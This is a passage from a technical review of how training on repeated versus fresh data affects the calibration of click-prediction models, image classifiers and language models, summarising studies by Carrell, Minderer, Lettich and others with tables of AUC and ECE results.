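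The ratio of 0.4 is exact only in the limit. Soudry and colleagues also worked out the remainder term in their formula, which in this example keeps the logits of the positive training examples about 0.85 larger in size than those of the negative ones. The shared weight is then nearer 4.4 when the training logits average about 10 in size, which raises the log loss on new examples to about 1.3. The logits grow slowly. Adding 1 to the size of every training logit takes about 2.7 times as many steps and adds about 0.12 to the log loss on new examples. The direction the weights approach also depends on the optimiser. In Soudry and colleagues' test, Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, did not approach the maximum-margin direction.

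### An unbiased gradient does not guarantee calibration

Aitchison's argument concerns the direction of the updates, but calibration depends on where the weights end up. In the example, a learning rate of 0.001 would bring b only to about 0.18 after a single pass through 1,000 examples. The model would be underconfident, giving a probability of 0.54 to an outcome that occurs 70% of the time. With a learning rate of 0.1, b would get close to the right value but keep fluctuating, and the final probability would typically be between 0.65 and 0.75. The same problem occurs in practice. *Calibration-then-Calculation* (2024) notes that click-prediction models often train for only one epoch, so they may not be fully optimised, and the constant term in their last layer varies from run to run. The paper corrects this term on part of the test data before comparing models on the rest.

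Starting weights matter for the same reason. Aitchison acknowledges that an already overfitted model may still be overfitted after a short single-pass run, and claims only that the run should not make the overfitting worse.

A model may also be too limited to be calibrated, however much fresh data it sees. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two equally common classes and a single input number. The number is spread evenly between −3 and 1 in the negative class and between −1 and 3 in the positive class. Between −1 and 1 the two labels are therefore equally likely, and outside that range the label is certain. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these probabilities. The curve with the lowest expected log loss predicts a positive label with probability 0.79 at 0.9, where the true probability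 is 0.5, and with probability 0.83 at 1.1, where the true probability is 1. A constant prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

A predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its outputs would lower its expected loss. Błasiok and colleagues extend this idea to models that are only nearly optimal. For squared loss, they show that the square of a smoothed calibration error is at most the reduction in loss that gentle adjustments of the outputs could achieve. If such adjustments can lower the loss by no more than 0.0001, the smoothed calibration error is at most 0.01. They prove similar results for other losses, including log loss, and Nakkiran and colleagues extend the connection to more than two classes.

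This condition is much weaker than having found the best possible model. A network can be stuck at a poor local minimum and still be calibrated, as long as relabelling its outputs could not correct its errors. Błasiok and colleagues think that large networks usually meet the condition, because a few extra layers can represent any simple adjustment of the outputs and training would probably find it. Logistic regression has no such layers. This part of their explanation is informal and concerns the expected loss on the whole population. They think it is reasonable to ignore the difference between training and test data when the sample is large enough, as in the single-epoch training of many language models. Aitchison's argument supports this assumption.

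A single pass may not be necessary to prevent overconfidence. Błasiok and colleagues attribute the good calibration of recent models to massive datasets, on which lowering the training loss also lowers the test loss by practically the same amount. This could still hold on a second pass if the model learned little about individual examples from the first. In the worked example, smaller private learning rates would make the model retain less about the labels after the first pass, so the second would do less harm.

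The argument also assumes that successive examples are independent draws. Datasets with duplicate examples, such as web text, can violate this assumption within one epoch. Finally, the argument assumes that test data come from the same distribution as the training data. If the share of positive labels in the worked example fell to 50% after training, a model that had correctly learned a probability of 0.7 would be overconfident by 20 percentage points.

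### Click-through-rate models get worse at the second epoch

Click-through-rate models estimate the probability that a user will click on an advertisement or a product. In *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2022) found that the test performance of these models at the online retailer Alibaba improved gradually during the first epoch and fell abruptly at the start of the second. They call this the one-epoch phenomenon and suggest it explains why most companies train such models on each example only once.

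They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked example above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so doubling all the logits would not change it. The drop therefore means that the click models became worse at telling clicked examples from unclicked ones, whereas the overconfident image classifiers kept getting better at choosing the right class.

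Their design helps explain why. Most inputs are IDs, such as product numbers. The model looks up a short vector for each ID, called an embedding, in a table, and dense layers combine the embeddings into a prediction. One Alibaba dataset had about 10 million examples and 22 million different IDs, and each product ID occurred only 11 times on average. The embedding of a rare ID is therefore much like a private weight in the worked example.

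Zhang and colleagues suggest that embeddings relate differently to the labels once the model has trained on an example. At the start of the second epoch, the dense layers quickly adapt to the embeddings of examples they have already seen, and this adaptation doesn't work for new ones. Several experiments support the hypothesis:

- At the start of the second epoch, clicked and unclicked training examples suddenly became easier to tell apart from their embeddings. No such change occurred on test examples.
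- Training only the dense layers after the first epoch reproduced the drop, while freezing them and training only the embeddings reduced it.
- The drop disappeared when they left out the product IDs, although the model then performed worse overall.
- Logistic regression, which has no dense layers, overfitted slightly but showed no sudden drop.

The size of the network made no clear difference. The drop occurred even when each embedding was a single number.

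### Remedies and a more direct test

*Multi-Epoch learning with Data Augmentation for Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2024) also traces the problem to the embeddings, and proposes resetting them at the start of each epoch while keeping the dense layers. In the worked example, this would reset all private weights to zero before every pass. The model would again predict each label from the shared weight alone, which would stay near 0.85.

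In *Adaptive Regularization for Large-Scale Sparse Feature Embedding Models*, Li and Lyu (2025) instead attribute the problem to the unchecked growth of embeddings, especially those of rare IDs. Their method shrinks each embedding in proportion to the number of steps since its last update, so the embeddings of rare IDs shrink most. The table gives their test AUC for a simple network on two public datasets, one of advertisement clicks (Avazu) and one based on Amazon electronics.

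| Data and method | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avazu, ordinary training | 0.7461 | 0.7205 | 0.7014 | 0.6883 |
| Avazu, embeddings reset each epoch | 0.7461 | 0.7498 | 0.7489 | 0.7485 |
| Avazu, adaptive regularisation | 0.7617 | 0.7631 | 0.7629 | 0.7629 |
| Amazon, ordinary training | 0.8482 | 0.8548 | 0.8335 | 0.8180 |
| Amazon, embeddings reset each epoch | 0.8482 | 0.8544 | 0.8556 | 0.8573 |
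| Amazon, adaptive regularisation | 0.8507 | 0.8683 | 0.8708 | 0.8686 |

Both remedies prevented the collapse. On Amazon, ordinary training improved in the second epoch and got worse only in the third, so the drop does not always come at the first repetition. Adaptive regularisation also helped on Avazu within the first epoch, so single-pass training alone did not give the best model. *Scaling Transformers for Discriminative Recommendation via Generative Pretraining* (2025) also describes overfitting within the first epoch of recommendation models. An unbiased gradient can't entirely prevent this overfitting, because a few examples give only a noisy estimate of a rare ID's embedding.

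The evidence on ordinary weight decay is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that it did not help. Li and Lyu applied it only to the embeddings and tuned its strength, which kept AUC on Avazu at about 0.758 for all four epochs but did not prevent the decline on Amazon.

Lettich and Gupta (2026), in *Beyond One Epoch*, give an explanation very close to Aitchison's. During the first epoch, the model predicts each label before that label has affected the embeddings. In later epochs, the embeddings contain a trace of the label, and the dense layers learn to rely on it. They work this out for an embedding that is the average of N noisy observations. If the true signal has variance τ² and each observation has noise of variance ν², the average has an error variance of Σ = ν²/N. The prediction is the embedding multiplied by a weight w, and the weight with the lowest expected squared error is

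- w = τ²/(τ² + Σ) for a fresh observation
- w = 1 for an observation that is already part of the average.

When τ² = ν², the best weight for new data is 0.5 for an ID that has occurred once, so repetition makes the model weight the embedding twice as heavily as it should. For an ID that has occurred ten times, the best weight is 0.91 and the error is small. This explains why rare IDs cause most of the problem.

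Lettich and Gupta tested the explanation without a second epoch. For each batch in the first epoch, they updated the embeddings, computed the predictions again and only then updated the dense layers, so the dense layers trained on embeddings that already contained traces of the labels. Validation log loss was higher than with ordinary training, by 13.1% on Amazon, 2.9% on MovieLens, a set of film ratings, and 1.9% on Avazu. Updating the dense layers first changed the loss by less than 0.5% on all three datasets. This is strong evidence that the traces themselves do harm, even if the model goes through the dataset only once. They do not settle how much of the damage in ordinary multi-epoch training comes from the traces.

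They also developed a penalty for relying too heavily on uncertain embeddings. With this penalty, average test log loss was 1.4% to 6.8% lower after four epochs than after one, although the improvement on MovieLens could have been due to chance.

### Did anyone measure calibration?

Zhang and colleagues reported AUC, as did Li and Lyu in their epoch-by-epoch comparison, but AUC cannot show miscalibration. Lettich and Gupta also reported log loss, and one of their results implies severe miscalibration. On Amazon, validation log loss rose from 0.475 after one epoch to about 0.95 after four. A calibrated model with two possible outcomes can't have an expected log loss above ln 2, or 0.693, which is the loss of a constant prediction of 0.5. At least 0.26 of the final loss therefore came from miscalibration. Test AUC fell only from 0.852 to 0.823, so the model could still rank examples fairly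 well. But on MovieLens, test AUC fell from 0.677 to 0.510, and the model could barely tell the classes apart.

These figures do not show that the Amazon model was overconfident, because probabilities that were too high or too low for all examples could also raise the loss. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) measures the ECE of click models and the difference between their average prediction and the actual click rate, but it trains all its models for three epochs, so it cannot show how a second pass changes their calibration.

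## Is it repetition or architecture that decides which image classifiers are calibrated?

Studies of image classifiers provide the calibration measurements that are missing for click models. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) trained the same network on repeated and on fresh images, and found severe overconfidence only when the images were repeated. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image classifiers and concluded that architecture was probably a major influence on calibration, while the amount of pretraining data made hardly any difference. The two papers disagree less than it seems, because the clearest differences between architectures appear only after temperature scaling, which removes the average overconfidence that repetition should cause.

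### A bound on test ECE

Carrell and colleagues start from an inequality:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

It holds for any two numbers that are not negative, so it is only a way of dividing the problem. The last term is the size of the calibration generalization gap. They then make two empirical claims about networks trained on log loss:

- Training ECE is close to zero, even while the network still misclassifies many of its training images.
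- The calibration generalization gap is no larger than the generalization gap in error, so |test ECE − training ECE| ≤ |test error − training error|.

If both claims hold, test ECE is at most slightly larger than the generalization gap in error. A network with a test error of 22% could then have a test ECE of up to about 2% if its training error is 20%, but up to 22% if it makes no training errors. On this account, more data, stronger regularisation and augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) improve calibration because they narrow the gap in error. Single-pass training should do the same, since a network has little opportunity to memorise images it trains on only once.

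Carrell and colleagues state both claims informally and say that neither is universally true. A very limited model can violate the first. For example, the logistic regression that Błasiok and colleagues constructed stays miscalibrated no matter how much data it trains on.

*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives some theoretical support for the second claim. It proves that training and test ECE are close, on average, if the trained model's outputs depend little on which particular examples were in its training set. It does not prove the exact inequality, that the gap between training and test ECE is at most the gap in error.

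### The same network on repeated and fresh images

Carrell and colleagues needed far more images than CIFAR-10 contains so that they could train networks without repeating any. They used CIFAR-5m, which Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi introduced in 2021. It has 5 million synthetic images for training and 1 million for testing. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 produced the images, and a large classifier labelled them with the same ten classes. Networks trained on CIFAR-5m do about as well on the real CIFAR-10 test images as networks trained on the real training images.

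The main runs trained a small vision transformer (ViT) on only two of the classes, cars and trucks. A ViT cuts a picture into square patches and combines them through attention, the mechanism that most language models use to combine words. One ViT trained on the same 10,000 images for 100 epochs. The other got 10,000 new images in each epoch, so both processed a million images, but the second processed each image only once. Neither run used augmentation.

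Early in the run with repeated images, test error was still above 20%, but training and test ECE were both below 0.05. By batch 992, the network was making most of its predictions with confidence of at least 0.9, and test ECE was rising even though test error was still falling. By batch 4,032, training error and training ECE were approaching zero, and test ECE was close to test error.

With fresh images, training and test ECE both approached zero. Test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05 over a wide range of test errors, so the network was calibrated even while it made many mistakes. The two runs had similar test ECE until about batch 500 and then diverged.

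Carrell and colleagues repeated the 100-epoch training with eight datasets of 500 to 10,000 images. Final test ECE rose roughly in a straight line with final test error. They found a similar trend with all ten classes. They also trained several other architectures on repeated images, including ResNets, older convolutional networks and the MLP-Mixer, another network that works on patches. In all of them, the calibration gap stayed below the error gap throughout training.

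These results show that the ViT, which Minderer and colleagues rank among the best-calibrated architectures, can also become severely overconfident. But the fresh-data results come mainly from the ViT, so they are weaker evidence that other architectures would stay calibrated.

### Why test ECE ends at test error

If a network keeps training after it fits its training set perfectly, its logits grow and its confidence in every test prediction approaches 1, so test ECE approaches test error. If 8% of the test predictions are wrong, test ECE approaches 1 − 0.92 = 0.08. Training error and training ECE are both zero in this limit, so the calibration gap and the error gap are both 0.08, and the second claim holds with equality.

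Real training runs end before this limit. Carrell and colleagues suggest that the small remaining difference between test ECE and test error came from finite training time, a learning rate still above zero, and the binning of confidences.

Morosini and colleagues give a formula for the training side. With more than two classes, the margin of an image is the true class's logit minus the largest of the other logits. If K is the number of classes and every training image has a margin of at least γ, where γ is positive, then

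training ECE ≤ (K − 1) e^(−γ)

When every training prediction is right, ECE is the average amount by which confidence falls short of 1, and a large margin makes this amount small. With ten classes, a minimum margin of 5 limits training ECE to 0.06, and a minimum margin of 10 limits it to 0.0004. The formula does not limit test ECE in this way, because a misclassified test image has a negative margin, which training does not directly raise.

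For a network that fits its training set perfectly, the second claim follows almost entirely from arithmetic, because an overconfident network's ECE can't exceed its error. The claim is more informative about networks that still make mistakes on their training data. If the training error is 15% and the test error is 20%, arithmetic alone limits the test ECE to 20%, while the two claims together limit it to about 5%.

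For single-pass training, the first claim matters more. If a network behaves the same on old and new images, its training and test ECE are equal, but both could be high. Morosini and colleagues found that training ECE is not always close to zero. In their small CIFAR-10 networks, it started low, rose as the updates became less stable, and fell again as the networks fitted the training set. This happened with several optimisers and learning rates, though the peak was much lower with Muon.

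Their networks trained for many epochs, so the experiment does not show that single-pass training would produce the same rise. But a network trained in a single pass may never fit its data closely enough to reach the final phase, in which training ECE must fall. It could therefore finish training while its calibration is temporarily poor.

### Repetition and dataset size vary together

Each run trains on a total of a million images, counting repeats, so a run that repeats its data more often has fewer distinct images. Comparing the two ViTs therefore cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of a small dataset.

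In the training curves, overconfidence appeared when the network made many updates on few images. ECE was low early in the run that repeated the same 10,000 images, so the small dataset did not immediately cause overconfidence. The run with fresh images received the same number of updates and stayed calibrated, so a large number of updates was not sufficient either.

The number of passes alone does not predict ECE well. All eight networks in the comparison of dataset sizes trained for 100 epochs, but their final ECE differed along with their test error. A network that trains on a million images for two or three epochs might therefore behave much more like the fresh-data ViT than like the one that trained on 10,000 images for 100 epochs. Carrell and colleagues did not test this, but their bound suggests that the result would depend on how much the extra passes widened the gap between training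 and test error.

### The comparison of 180 classifiers

Minderer and colleagues selected models from 16 families that differ in architecture, training method or both. Most older families are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. ResNets are convolutional, including BiT, a family of large ResNets from 2020. ViTs and MLP-Mixers do not use convolution in this way. Like ViTs, MLP-Mixers cut a picture into patches, but they combine the patches with fully connected layers instead of attention.

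Many of the models were first trained on a large general collection of images (pretraining) and then trained further on ImageNet (fine-tuning). Minderer and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet validation images to fit temperatures and the other 40,000 to measure error and ECE.

Before temperature scaling, MLP-Mixer, ViT and BiT were all more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and the networks Guo and colleagues had tested. The three families overlapped, so the newer architectures had no clear advantage over BiT's ResNets.

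After temperature scaling, ViTs had a lower ECE than BiT models with the same accuracy. Larger models within a family usually had a lower error but a slightly higher ECE. For example, one ViT had an error of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, while a smaller one had an error of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010. Changing the size of a BiT model traded error against ECE but did not make its ECE as low as that of a ViT with the same error.

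Minderer and colleagues then examined whether pretraining could explain the differences by comparing BiT models pretrained on ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k and the still larger JFT-300. The table gives ECE on ImageNet after temperature scaling for a small and a larger BiT model.

| BiT model | 1.3 million pretraining images | 12.8 million | 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| R50x1 (smaller) | 0.0185 | 0.0182 | 0.0185 |
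| R101x3 (larger) | 0.0272 | 0.0311 | 0.0236 |

The largest collection has about 230 times as many images as the smallest, which the paper rounds to 300-fold. More pretraining data reduced classification error, but ECE hardly changed for the smaller model and showed no consistent trend for the larger one.

These models also differed in how long they were pretrained, so Minderer and colleagues ran further experiments that varied only the number of pretraining images or only the number of updates. The number of images again had little consistent effect on ECE. More updates made the models more accurate but slightly less calibrated. In the larger BiT model, error fell from 23.2% to 17.6% while ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.028.

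"Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" suggests that architecture matters, particularly whether a network has convolution's built-in preference for local patterns, because neither model size nor pretraining accounted for the differences between families. This argument by elimination doesn't rule out training recipes, which also differ between families, and the pretraining experiments used only BiT.

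The paper's own comparisons contain evidence that training matters too. SimCLR and BiT models share the basic ResNet architecture, but SimCLR models were pretrained without labels. At the same accuracy, SimCLR had a higher ECE than BiT after temperature scaling.

Small differences in these ECE values are also hard to interpret. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins, which leaves 400 test images in each. In a bin where the true accuracy is 0.9, the measured accuracy would differ from it by about 0.012 on average by chance. A perfectly calibrated model could therefore have a measured ECE of around 0.01, so an ECE of 0.0185 may be largely sampling noise.

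Minderer and colleagues found that changing the number of bins could reverse the apparent relation between accuracy and ECE among BiT models. But the main differences between families persisted when they used log loss, the Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) and other versions of ECE.

### What temperature scaling and fine-tuning conceal

Temperature scaling is useful for comparing architectures because it removes differences in average confidence, which can depend on things like how long training lasted. It is much less useful for testing whether repetition causes overconfidence, because after scaling, even Guo and colleagues' severely overconfident 110-layer ResNet looks almost the same as a network that was never overconfident. The three nearly equal ECE values for the smaller BiT model therefore don't measure how overconfident it was before scaling.

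The unscaled results do not support the repetition hypothesis, however. Minderer and colleagues found no consistent effect of pretraining data on calibration before temperature scaling either. In the experiment with a fixed number of updates, each image was repeated more often when the pretraining set was smaller. If repetition during pretraining caused lasting overconfidence, the models with the smallest sets should have been the worst calibrated.

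But all the models except CLIP finished training on the same 1.3 million ImageNet images, whatever they had seen earlier. Fine-tuning for a new set of classes usually involves a new last layer, and the size of that layer's weights strongly affects confidence. The experiment therefore tests whether repetition in an earlier stage still affects calibration after fine-tuning. It does not compare repeated with fresh data in the stage that sets the final probabilities.

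BiT is the most informative case. Before temperature scaling, its models were much better calibrated than the ResNet that Guo and colleagues tested on ImageNet. After scaling, Minderer and colleagues found BiT's calibration consistent with that ResNet's. A change in training may therefore have removed most of the average overconfidence, while the miscalibration left after scaling was still typical of ResNets. If so, training mainly determines average confidence, and architecture mainly affects the smaller error that a single temperature cannot correct.

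The bound that Carrell and colleagues propose cannot be used to decide between the architectures, because it sets only an upper limit. On ImageNet, the two ViTs had test errors of 11.8% and 19.4%, so the limit could be many times higher than their ECE of 1% to 2%. ViTs might have a lower ECE than ResNets because the gap between their training and test error is smaller, or for some unrelated reason. Finding out would require the training error of each family as well as its test error.

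A decisive experiment would use the same recipe to train several architectures on both repeated and fresh images, and report ECE before and after temperature scaling. Carrell and colleagues came close with their runs on repeated images, but they compared these directly with fresh data for only one architecture.

### Newer convolutional networks

If convolution itself caused poor calibration, later convolutional networks should be worse calibrated than transformers. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) tested this with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that adopts several design choices and training methods from transformers. They compared it with BiT, ViT and Swin, a transformer that applies attention within small windows. All the models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives the range of ECE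 within each family without temperature scaling. For the third column, images were prepared in the same standard way for all models, and for the fourth, they were prepared as each model's software library recommends.

| Family | Type | ECE, standard preparation | ECE, recommended preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT (6 models) | convolutional | 3.5% to 9.4% | 1.2% to 6.3% |
| ConvNeXt (3 models) | convolutional | 2.3% to 2.9% | 2.3% to 2.9% |
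| ViT (2 models) | transformer | 1.4% to 1.8% | 1.4% to 1.7% |
| Swin (2 models) | transformer | 5.5% to 8.4% | 5.7% to 8.5% |

ViT had the lowest ECE when the test images were prepared in the standard way, but Swin, the other transformer family, had a higher ECE than ConvNeXt. With the recommended preparation, the best BiT model had an ECE of 1.2%, slightly lower than either ViT model. Changing the size and cropping of the test images therefore affected BiT's ECE as much as the choice between some architectures did.

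Pinto and colleagues also tested three models without the larger pretraining set. Without it, ECE rose for both ConvNeXt models, from 2.3% to 3.9% for the larger one, but fell from 8.5% to 5.1% for Swin. Pretraining on more images therefore did not improve the calibration of every architecture.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) evaluated many more models, 326 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, and found no statistically significant difference in calibration between convolutional networks and transformers of similar size. The average calibration error was 0.0048 for the 46 convolutional networks in that comparison and 0.0046 for the 46 transformers. These values combine ECE with a related measure that covers all classes, so they are much smaller than ordinary ECE and not comparable with it.

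Training on more images had a much clearer association with calibration. The average error of 14 convolutional networks was 0.0048 after training on ImageNet alone and 0.0026 after training on ImageNet-21k, a reduction of 46%. For 16 transformers, it was 0.0046 and 0.0027, a reduction of 41%. Both reductions are statistically significant. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the larger dataset leads to more general features and less overfitting, which agrees with the account of Carrell and colleagues.

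This seems to contradict the BiT results, in which more pretraining data did not help. But Hesse and colleagues compared models that other researchers had trained, and the versions trained on ImageNet-21k may also differ in other aspects of their training. Minderer and colleagues controlled the amount of data more carefully, but for only one model family. It is therefore plausible that the data affects the calibration of the newer models, but less certain than the size of the reductions suggests.

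### Many epochs without overconfidence

Hesse and colleagues also compared three training recipes that differ mainly in length. Across 19 architectures, calibration error averaged 0.0048 after 100 epochs, 0.0026 after 300 and 0.0030 after 600. The same architectures averaged 0.0044 with their usual training. Both longer recipes therefore had better calibration than the shortest, whereas Minderer and colleagues found that calibration got worse when they lengthened BiT's pretraining.

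These recipes use augmentation and a different training objective, so they don't repeat the data in the same way as the CIFAR-5m experiment. With augmentation, a network seldom sees exactly the same picture twice, even over 300 epochs. The altered copies still show the same objects with the same labels, so they are not equivalent to new images, but they make individual pictures harder to memorise.

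Label smoothing can also prevent overconfidence. It takes a small share λ of each training label's probability from the recorded class and spreads it equally over all classes. With λ = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target for the recorded class is about 0.9 instead of 1. Log loss is then lowest at a probability of about 0.9, so training no longer pushes the logits towards infinity. A network that fits these labels perfectly is underconfident on its training images, because it is always right but only about 90% confident.

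Minderer and colleagues found that EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only family they studied that was trained with label smoothing, was strongly underconfident. In a separate experiment, they trained EfficientNets with different amounts of smoothing. Some smoothing gave the lowest ECE before temperature scaling, but after scaling, the networks trained without smoothing were the best calibrated. Smoothing had mainly lowered average confidence, which temperature scaling could do more precisely.

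Underconfidence has since become common among accurate image classifiers. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found it in ConvNeXt and in two recent transformers, BEiT and EVA. Their ConvNeXt was more accurate than their ViT but had a much higher ECE until they applied temperature scaling.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
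| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| ViT | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |

Temperature scaling reversed the order of the two models, so which architecture is better calibrated depends on whether the comparison includes average confidence. Hekler and colleagues say the underconfidence could come from the architecture, the pretraining data, or training methods such as augmentation and regularisation, but they did not try to separate these causes. The presence or absence of convolution is an unlikely explanation, because the underconfidence occurs in a convolutional network as well as in two transformers.

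The ECE of 0.094 is also more than three times the 0.029 that Pinto and colleagues measured for a ConvNeXt of the same size. The two papers report slightly different accuracies, 86.2% and 85.5%, so they may have tested different trained weights. If so, the same architecture can be fairly well calibrated or clearly underconfident, depending on its training.

The optimiser can have a similar effect. Morosini and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 10,000 updates. Test ECE was 0.081 with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and 0.020 with SAM, an optimiser that favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. SAM also reduced test error from 24.8% to 15.0%. The architecture and training images were the same in both cases.

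### Smaller datasets and pretrained models

Minderer and colleagues found that transformers were better calibrated than convolutional networks on ImageNet, but this advantage did not carry over to the medical images that Hekler and colleagues tested. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned models on four collections, ranging from 780 breast ultrasound images to about 109,000 retinal scans. The two convolutional families, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than the two transformer families on all four. They were also more accurate. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolution suits the small local patterns that distinguish medical images, though they did not test this explanation directly.

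Pretraining seems to matter more when the final dataset is small. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, which included classifying medical images, animal photographs and drawings. Some classifiers started from random weights and others from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on very broad datasets. Those that started from foundation models were consistently better calibrated, both on familiar data and on data from other sources, such as different hospitals or scanners. The advantage remained with every calibration method the researchers applied, so it was not only a difference in average confidence.

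In the BiT experiments, even the models with the least pretraining had trained on 1.3 million images, which may be why more data made little difference to them. A classifier trained from random weights on a small dataset is much more likely to memorise its images. Pretraining may narrow the gap in error by giving the network useful features before it trains on the small dataset. Architecture could also contribute, since only one of the six designs that Roschewitz and colleagues trained from random weights was a ViT, while several of the foundation models were.

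However, a broad pretraining set does not guarantee calibration on a new task. Vision-language models learn to match pictures with descriptions, and can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. Minderer and colleagues found that CLIP, one such model, was well calibrated on ImageNet given its accuracy. But across 24 vision-language models, Hesse and colleagues measured an average calibration error of 0.0337, compared with 0.0044 for the same kinds of image network trained in the standard way. The vision-language models had not trained to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so their training had not directly fitted their confidence to that task.

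## Do language models see their data only once, and are they calibrated?

Language models repeat their data far less than image classifiers do, but most recent ones do not see every document exactly once. Developers often repeat good sources two to eight times and leave out much of the rest. Base models are usually well calibrated on next tokens and short answers, but researchers have seldom measured calibration while varying repetition, so this does not show that single-pass training causes the good calibration.

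### Sources that developers repeat on purpose

*Beam*, a language model from the company Reflection, has 501 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for each token. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its pretraining data contained 13.7 trillion distinct tokens and the model trained on 23.8 trillion, an average of 1.73 passes over the data. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives similar counts for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The table shows the main sources for both, in billions of tokens.

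| Model | Source | Distinct tokens | Tokens in the training mix | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | English web pages | 5,519 | 8,331 | 1.5 |
| | Web pages in other languages | 1,669 | 1,191 | 0.7 |
| | Code | 3,647 | 8,444 | 2.3 |
| | Science, technology and mathematics | 2,689 | 5,683 | 2.1 |
| Olmo 3 | Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 0.6 |
| | Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 0.8 |
| | Code | 137 | 409 | 3.0 |
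| | Papers with their original LaTeX | 21.4 | 50.8 | 2.4 |
| | Web pages about mathematics | 34.1 | 152 | 4.5 |

A source with an average below 1 can still contain repeated text. Olmo 3's developers sorted their web pages by topic and estimated quality, discarded the lowest-ranked pages and included the best ones up to seven times. They then trained the smaller model for what they call one epoch of the resulting mix. One pass through several copies amounts to several passes, as Komatsuzaki pointed out, so a model reported as trained for "one epoch" may have seen some documents several times.

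Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) list the number of passes over each training source for their model, Soofi S, in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. In the first phase of pretraining, they repeated the best web pages and the synthetic text two to six times and left out web pages of medium quality. This turned about 16.35 trillion tokens into a pool of about 23.05 trillion. Good German text was scarce, and one collection of German web pages appears in the pool 8.4 times. Training used only about 20 trillion tokens of the pool, so if it drew evenly from all sources, the model saw this collection about seven times.

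Small collections of good text are particularly likely to be repeated. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a dataset of public-domain and openly licensed text, the developers assumed that the smaller sources were high-quality and set the mix so that a model would see them six times in a training run of one trillion tokens.

A strict single pass is possible if the training run is short enough. *OPEN-1B* (2026) assembled about 450 billion tokens and trained a model on 400 billion of them. The run covered 0.89 of an epoch of each source and repeated no document. But Beam trained on about 60 times as many tokens.

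### Copies that are already in the data

Web text also contains many copies that nobody added on purpose. Olmo 3's developers started deduplication with 38.7 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed them in three steps:

- **Exact copies.** These made up 67% of the documents, and removing them left 12.8 billion.
- **Near-duplicates.** Pages that differed only in details such as headers made up 23% of the rest, and removing them left 9.8 billion.
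- **Repeated passages.** Removing long passages that occurred more than once cut the text by another 14% and left 9.7 billion documents.

The developers looked for near-duplicates separately in each of 32 parts of the data, so near-duplicates in different parts may have survived. Beam's raw web data were similarly repetitive. Removing exact copies alone reduced 245 billion pages to 97 billion.

Some developers put part of this repetition back, because a page that many sites have copied is more likely to be good. In the training mix described in *K2-V2* (2025), a web page with two to five duplicates in the original data appeared three times, and one with more than a thousand appeared ten times. Pages with duplicates made up about 37% of the mix.

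Deduplication also misses text that repeats content in different words. The data for Soofi S included rephrased web pages, pages turned into questions and answers, and German translations of English pages. Training can therefore repeat a fact many times without repeating a sentence. Even OPEN-1B may have been trained on some pages more than once, because two of its sources, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, come from Common Crawl and could overlap.

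### Later stages that reuse data

After the main part of pretraining, developers usually continue with a smaller amount of carefully selected data, a stage often called midtraining. Some of this data comes from the first stage. Olmo 3's midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens included about 22 billion from high-quality web pages and 5 billion from academic PDFs. The developers kept these to avoid too sudden a change in the data. The next stage, which prepared the model for longer texts, combined long documents with midtraining data.

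Other models follow the same pattern:

- Beam's first midtraining stage had 850 billion tokens, of which 10% were pretraining data. Its developers kept these partly to prevent overfitting to the new material.
- For Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2, *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists a mathematics collection of 10.7 billion tokens that occurs twice in a midtraining sample of 100 billion tokens and four times in one of 300 billion.
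- According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model trained in four phases on increasingly long texts. Each phase took 37 to 39 billion tokens from a sample of the data for an earlier stage.

This repetition violates the independence condition in Aitchison's argument. The size of the resulting bias depends on how much the model retains from the earlier pass. One or two extra passes may do little harm, since even the CIFAR-10 network that Mukhoti and colleagues trained was still fairly well calibrated after 150 passes.

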